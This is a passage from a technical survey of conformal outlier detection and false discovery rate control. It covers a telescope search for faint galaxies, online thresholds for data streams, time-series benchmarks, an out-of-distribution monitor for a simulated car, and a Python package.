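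Reweighting makes most sense when the weights are known from how the data were sampled, the overlap is large, and new inliers are expensive to verify. It makes less sense when the operator has to estimate the weights from a clean sample of the new population, since that sample could be used for calibration instead. But a few hundred clean inputs may be too few for a large batch with rare outliers, in which case several thousand reweighted ones could be more useful.

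A new calibration set taken from the deployed system will probably contain some unnoticed outliers, which Label-Trim can handle. A hospital with 2,500 unchecked scans from its new scanner could have a radiologist review the 50 highest-scoring ones, remove the true outliers, and calibrate on the rest. Any remaining outliers would be more likely to reduce the test's power than to cause extra false alarms.

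## Use on data streams, vehicles and telescopes

Most applications outside standard benchmarks are simulator studies or analyses of recorded data. The application closest to the theory is a search for faint galaxies. Astronomers tested millions of candidates in recorded telescope data and used the results in their research.

### A search for distant galaxies

The data come from MUSE, an instrument on the Very Large Telescope in Chile that images a small patch of sky at about 3,700 wavelengths. Each observation produces a cube of more than 300 million cells, each recording the brightness at one position and wavelength. A very distant galaxy may appear in this cube only as a small bright blob, produced by hydrogen gas emitting light at a particular wavelength, the Lyman-alpha line.

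*ORIGIN* (Mary, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes software that searches for these blobs. The software removes the light of bright objects and scores every cell by how well its surroundings match the shape of an emission line. It then keeps the local maxima, the cells that score higher than all 26 of their neighbours. Each local maximum is an input to test, and the null hypothesis is that there is no galaxy there.

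Nobody has a reliable formula for how high these maxima would be in a cube without galaxies, so the software builds a null sample by searching the same cube for dips in brightness instead of peaks. Under mild assumptions, noise produces dips and peaks of the same size equally often, while an emission line produces only a peak, so the scores of the dips can serve as calibration scores. The software takes them only from background regions, away from bright objects.

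The example that Mary and Roquain analyse tests 3.3 million peaks against 2.3 million dips. BH at α = 0.2 flagged 105 peaks, and 14 dips scored above the cutoff. Since there are 1.44 times as many peaks as dips, this suggests about 20 false flags, or 19% of the 105. Conformal p-values add 1 to the count of dips, which would raise the estimate to 20.6%, slightly above the target, although Mary and Roquain report that both versions flag the same 105 peaks. They estimate that at least 50 galaxies were fairly easy to detect, so by their rule for the required calibration size, about 330,000 dips would have been enough.

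The FDR guarantee requires peaks without galaxies to be exchangeable with the dips. Mary and Roquain consider their independence assumption plausible because the peaks and dips are a small fraction of the cells. But the peaks come from the whole cube and the dips only from the background, so light left over from bright objects could cause false peaks that the dips do not represent.

Expert checks provide separate evidence that the method finds real galaxies. In a cube with 30 hours of exposure, ORIGIN found 791 emission lines from 446 sources, with a target of at most 20% false detections. Mary and Roquain do not explain how their 105 peaks relate to this longer list. Experts confirmed 248 distant Lyman-alpha galaxies and 133 nearer galaxies. Of these confirmed sources, 86 had no counterpart in Hubble Space Telescope images. The 65 unconfirmed sources may still be real, because some real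 lines are too faint for experts to determine the galaxy's distance.

Bacon, Mary and colleagues (2021), in *The MUSE Extremely Deep Field*, then ran ORIGIN on a 140-hour exposure and found 2,137 emission lines from 1,002 sources. After inspecting the inner part of the field and adding candidates from Hubble images, they catalogued 733 sources. They combined this catalogue with earlier ones to find regions crowded with galaxies. In five of these regions, they probably detected faint light from the filaments of gas that connect galaxies. The FDR target applies to the emission lines, not to the filament detections.

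### P-values for inputs that arrive one at a time

The astronomers had the whole data cube before they had to decide anything, but a bank that screens payments has to decide on each one as it arrives, before it can run Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) on the complete batch.

One option is to add each input to the reference set after testing it. If all the inputs are exchangeable, the rank of the newest score is independent of the order of the earlier ones. For example, the fourth score has a one-in-four chance of being the highest so far, whether or not the third was the highest of the first three. Smoothed p-values, which use a random fraction to spread each rank evenly over an interval, are then uniform and independent, but they are not independent if the calibration set is fixed.

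Adding every new input to the reference set contaminates it with outliers, but leaving out the flagged inputs removes the most unusual inliers and makes later p-values too small. In *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) study streams in which the operator later learns, for some inputs, whether they were outliers. They update the reference set over time so that the inliers' p-values are valid and independent.

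### Thresholds that depend on past decisions

Online FDR rules give each input its own threshold, calculated from earlier decisions. A widely used rule, LORD++, keeps the sum of all thresholds so far at or below α times the number of flags, or at or below α if nothing has been flagged. It starts with a small total to divide among the thresholds and adds to that total after each flag.

Suppose α = 0.1, the starting budget is 0.05, and the rule allots a fraction 1/(t(t + 1)) of it to test t. These fractions add up to 1. The first three thresholds are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the tenth is 0.00045. If the tenth input is flagged, the next threshold rises to about 0.025.

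If each inlier's p-value is valid given the past decisions, the expected number of false flags is at most the expected sum of the thresholds. The rule keeps that sum at or below α times the number of flags, so it controls the marginal FDR, the expected number of false flags divided by the expected number of flags (again counting at least one). Lu and colleagues note that the rule also controls the ordinary FDR if each inlier's p-value is independent of all the other p-values. SAFFRON, a related rule, estimates the share of inliers from the larger p-values, much as Storey's correction does for BH.

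These proofs do not cover ordinary conformal p-values from a fixed calibration set, because those depend on each other. There are several ways around this:

- With p-values adjusted for the calibration set in hand, LORD++ works for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, provided the inputs are independent.
- A rule that Lu and colleagues attribute to Fischer and colleagues (2024) requires only PRDS, which these p-values satisfy.
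- Rules based on e-values, such as e-LOND, allow any dependence.
- Lu and colleagues combine their updated calibration sets with a modified online rule and prove control of the marginal FDR. When the operator confirms that an earlier input was an outlier, the rule returns the budget spent on it to later tests.

The lower limit on conformal p-values is a more immediate obstacle. With 999 calibration points, no p-value can be below 0.001, but in the example above the threshold falls below 0.001 at the seventh test. If LORD++ flags none of the first six inputs, it cannot flag any later ones.

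Spreading the budget over more tests helps only a little. Before the first flag, the thresholds never rise and add up to at most 0.05, so the threshold for test t is at most 0.05/t. After the 50th test, this is below 0.001, the smallest p-value possible with 999 calibration points, so nothing can be flagged. Adding each input to the reference set extends this limit only to the 52nd test. If 0.5% of inputs are outliers, the first 50 have a 78% chance of containing none. Flagging the 1,000th input after 999 without a flag would require at least 19,999 calibration points.

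*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) proposes rules for changing the threshold when anomalies are rare and tests depend on each other over time. In experiments with networked sensors, *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) found that a fixed threshold could detect more anomalies but exceeded the false discovery rate (FDR) limit, especially when anomalies were rare. Thresholds based on past flags stayed within the limit.

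### Correlation between successive inputs

Successive inputs from a camera or sensor usually resemble each other, which breaks exchangeability even if nothing unusual happens.

As an extreme example, suppose the score drifts as a random walk, moving up or down by a random amount at each step, and the operator compares each score with the previous 99. If the scores were exchangeable, the newest would be the highest of the 100 with probability 1%. For a random walk with symmetric, continuous steps, the probability is 5.7%. With 999 earlier scores, it is 1.8% instead of 0.1%, so a longer window increases the relative error.

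In a study of road traffic, *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure exceeded its target false discovery rate of 5%, reaching 7.2% on artificial anomalies and 8.9% on documented real events. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction lowered these rates to 4.1% and 3.8%, and reduced recall only from 76% to 72%. The correction does not fix p-values that are themselves too small, so this result may not carry over to other streams.

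### Ship tracks and time series

Laxhammar and Falkman developed their detectors for the paths of ships and other moving objects, and tested them on stored trajectories, not in live surveillance. An operator wants to know during the voyage if a ship is behaving strangely, but checking its path after every new position creates many chances for a false alarm.

Their 2011 detector avoids this problem by using the directed Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the new path's most distant point is from a reference path. Once a ship has strayed 5 km from a normal route, this distance stays at 5 km or more, whatever the ship does next. If the score is the average distance to the nearest reference paths, it can never fall as the voyage continues. With fixed calibration scores from complete voyages, the p-value can therefore never rise. An alarm raised halfway through would also have been raised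 at the end, so checking at every step does not increase the false-alarm rate for the voyage.

Most time series have no such natural endpoint, and what counts as normal may change. Ishimtsev and colleagues therefore use a moving training window and compare each new score with a queue of recent scores. Their main detector treats the latest 19 values as one point and measures its average distance to its 27 nearest neighbours.

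The test replayed labelled series from two collections, Numenta and Yahoo, which contain real and artificial data. The Numenta scoring system rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. The table compares conformal p-values with a simple rescaling of the same distances. "Pruning" means suppressing further alarms for a while after each strong one.

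| Detector | Numenta data | Yahoo data |
|---|---|---|
| 27 neighbours, rescaled | −54.9 | 36.1 |
| 27 neighbours, conformal | −34.0 | 36.1 |
| 27 neighbours, rescaled, with pruning | 54.9 | 63.8 |
| 27 neighbours, conformal, with pruning | 56.8 | 64.3 |
| One neighbour, single values, rescaled | −291.0 | 16.9 |
| One neighbour, single values, conformal | 53.8 | 37.6 |
| Numenta's own detector | 70.1 | 41.0 |

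For the main detector, pruning mattered far more than the conformal step, but the conformal step made a large difference for the simplest detector, the local outlier factor. *Conformalized density- and distance-based anomaly detection in time-series data* (Burnaev and Ishimtsev, 2016), an earlier version of this work, reports that the conformal step raised that detector's Numenta score from 6.4 to 36.7.

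These scores measure how well the detectors perform on the benchmark, not whether their p-values are valid. Each detector's alarm threshold was chosen to maximise its score, and Ishimtsev and colleagues tuned the main detector's settings on the same collections. They don't establish how much correlation between inputs affects the p-values. Even for independent data, their guarantee for a similar method with a moving calibration set is loose. With 600 calibration scores and a cutoff of 0.5%, it ensures with 90% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is at most 4.9%.

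### A monitor for a simulated car

An operator may care more about whether a camera's surroundings have changed than about any single frame. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a monitor to detect such changes and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car ahead, and a second program controlled the brakes. The researchers trained the network in light rain, up to 20 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. In heavier rain, its distance estimates could be wrong by several metres, enough to cause a crash.

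The study tested two outlier scores. The first comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it with some randomness. The monitor makes several reconstructions of each frame and uses their squared errors as scores. The second comes from a deep support vector data description (SVDD), a network trained to map normal images close to a central point. The score is the squared distance between the mapped frame and that point. Both methods rank these scores among those of 2,040 calibration images.

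The monitor combines several p-values with a martingale, which works like a gambler's capital in a series of fair bets. For a chosen ε between 0 and 1, each p-value multiplies the capital by

ε × p^(ε − 1).

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, while a p-value of 0.81 reduces it by 44%. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the average multiplier is 1, so large gains in capital are evidence of a change. The monitor averages the result over all values of ε. For the autoencoder, it combines the p-values of one frame's reconstructions and adds up the evidence over successive frames. For the SVDD, it combines the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 frames.

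Rain stayed within the training range in 108 of 200 simulated drives and exceeded it in the other 92. With each of 12 combinations of method and settings, the monitor raised zero to two false alarms in the 108 normal drives and detected all 92 others. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or about 0.6 to 1 second, after the rain exceeded 20. In a second simulation, the monitor detected all 105 attempts to mislead a self-driving car with lines painted on the road, 69 of which caused a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos give no false-alarm count for that simulation.

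These results are promising, but they don't establish a false-alarm rate for a real car. Even with zero false alarms in 108 drives, the true rate could be as high as one in 37 drives at 95% confidence. The researchers also chose the alarm settings by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, and they don't describe testing those settings on separate drives. The autoencoder took about 75 milliseconds per frame with 20 reconstructions, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds. The SVDD took about 2 milliseconds.

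Conformal theory does not guarantee the monitor's false-alarm rate either. Reconstructions of the same frame share whatever is unusual about it, so their p-values tend to be small together. In one normal drive, the p-values fell briefly because the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly. Successive frames are also correlated, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a martingale over the whole drive would keep growing even on normal data. They therefore compute it over a short window and assume that the frames in the window are roughly exchangeable.

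### The nonconform package

In May 2026, Hennhöfer and colleagues described nonconform, a Python package that computes conformal p-values, applies BH and can monitor a stream with martingales. It can also calibrate a detector already in use without retraining it. They warn that some popular detectors are unsuitable because their scoring rule changes after training.

In an example on the Shuttle data, an isolation forest with 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.2 found 99% of the outliers, and 18% of its flags were false. This was one run on a benchmark, so it illustrates the software but does not estimate the FDR.

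For streams, the package can raise an alarm when a martingale that starts at 1 reaches a chosen level, such as 100. If the stream never changes and each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, the probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. P-values from a fixed calibration set do not meet this condition, and a martingale can grow simply because the inliers' p-values are slightly uneven. For nearly half of calibration sets with 1,000 points, a martingale averaged over ε would eventually cross any alarm level, even if the stream never changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore describe their fixed-split example, a stream of 2,000 inputs, as illustrative.

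### Medical use

Neither Vejling and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report an FDR measured in live clinical use. Vejling and colleagues' test of retinal images from different suppliers was retrospective, and Lu and colleagues use diabetes prediction to motivate their method. In diabetes prediction, feedback could come from an expert who later confirms a patient's true condition. If experts examine only the flagged patients, the operator learns about false alarms but not about missed cases.
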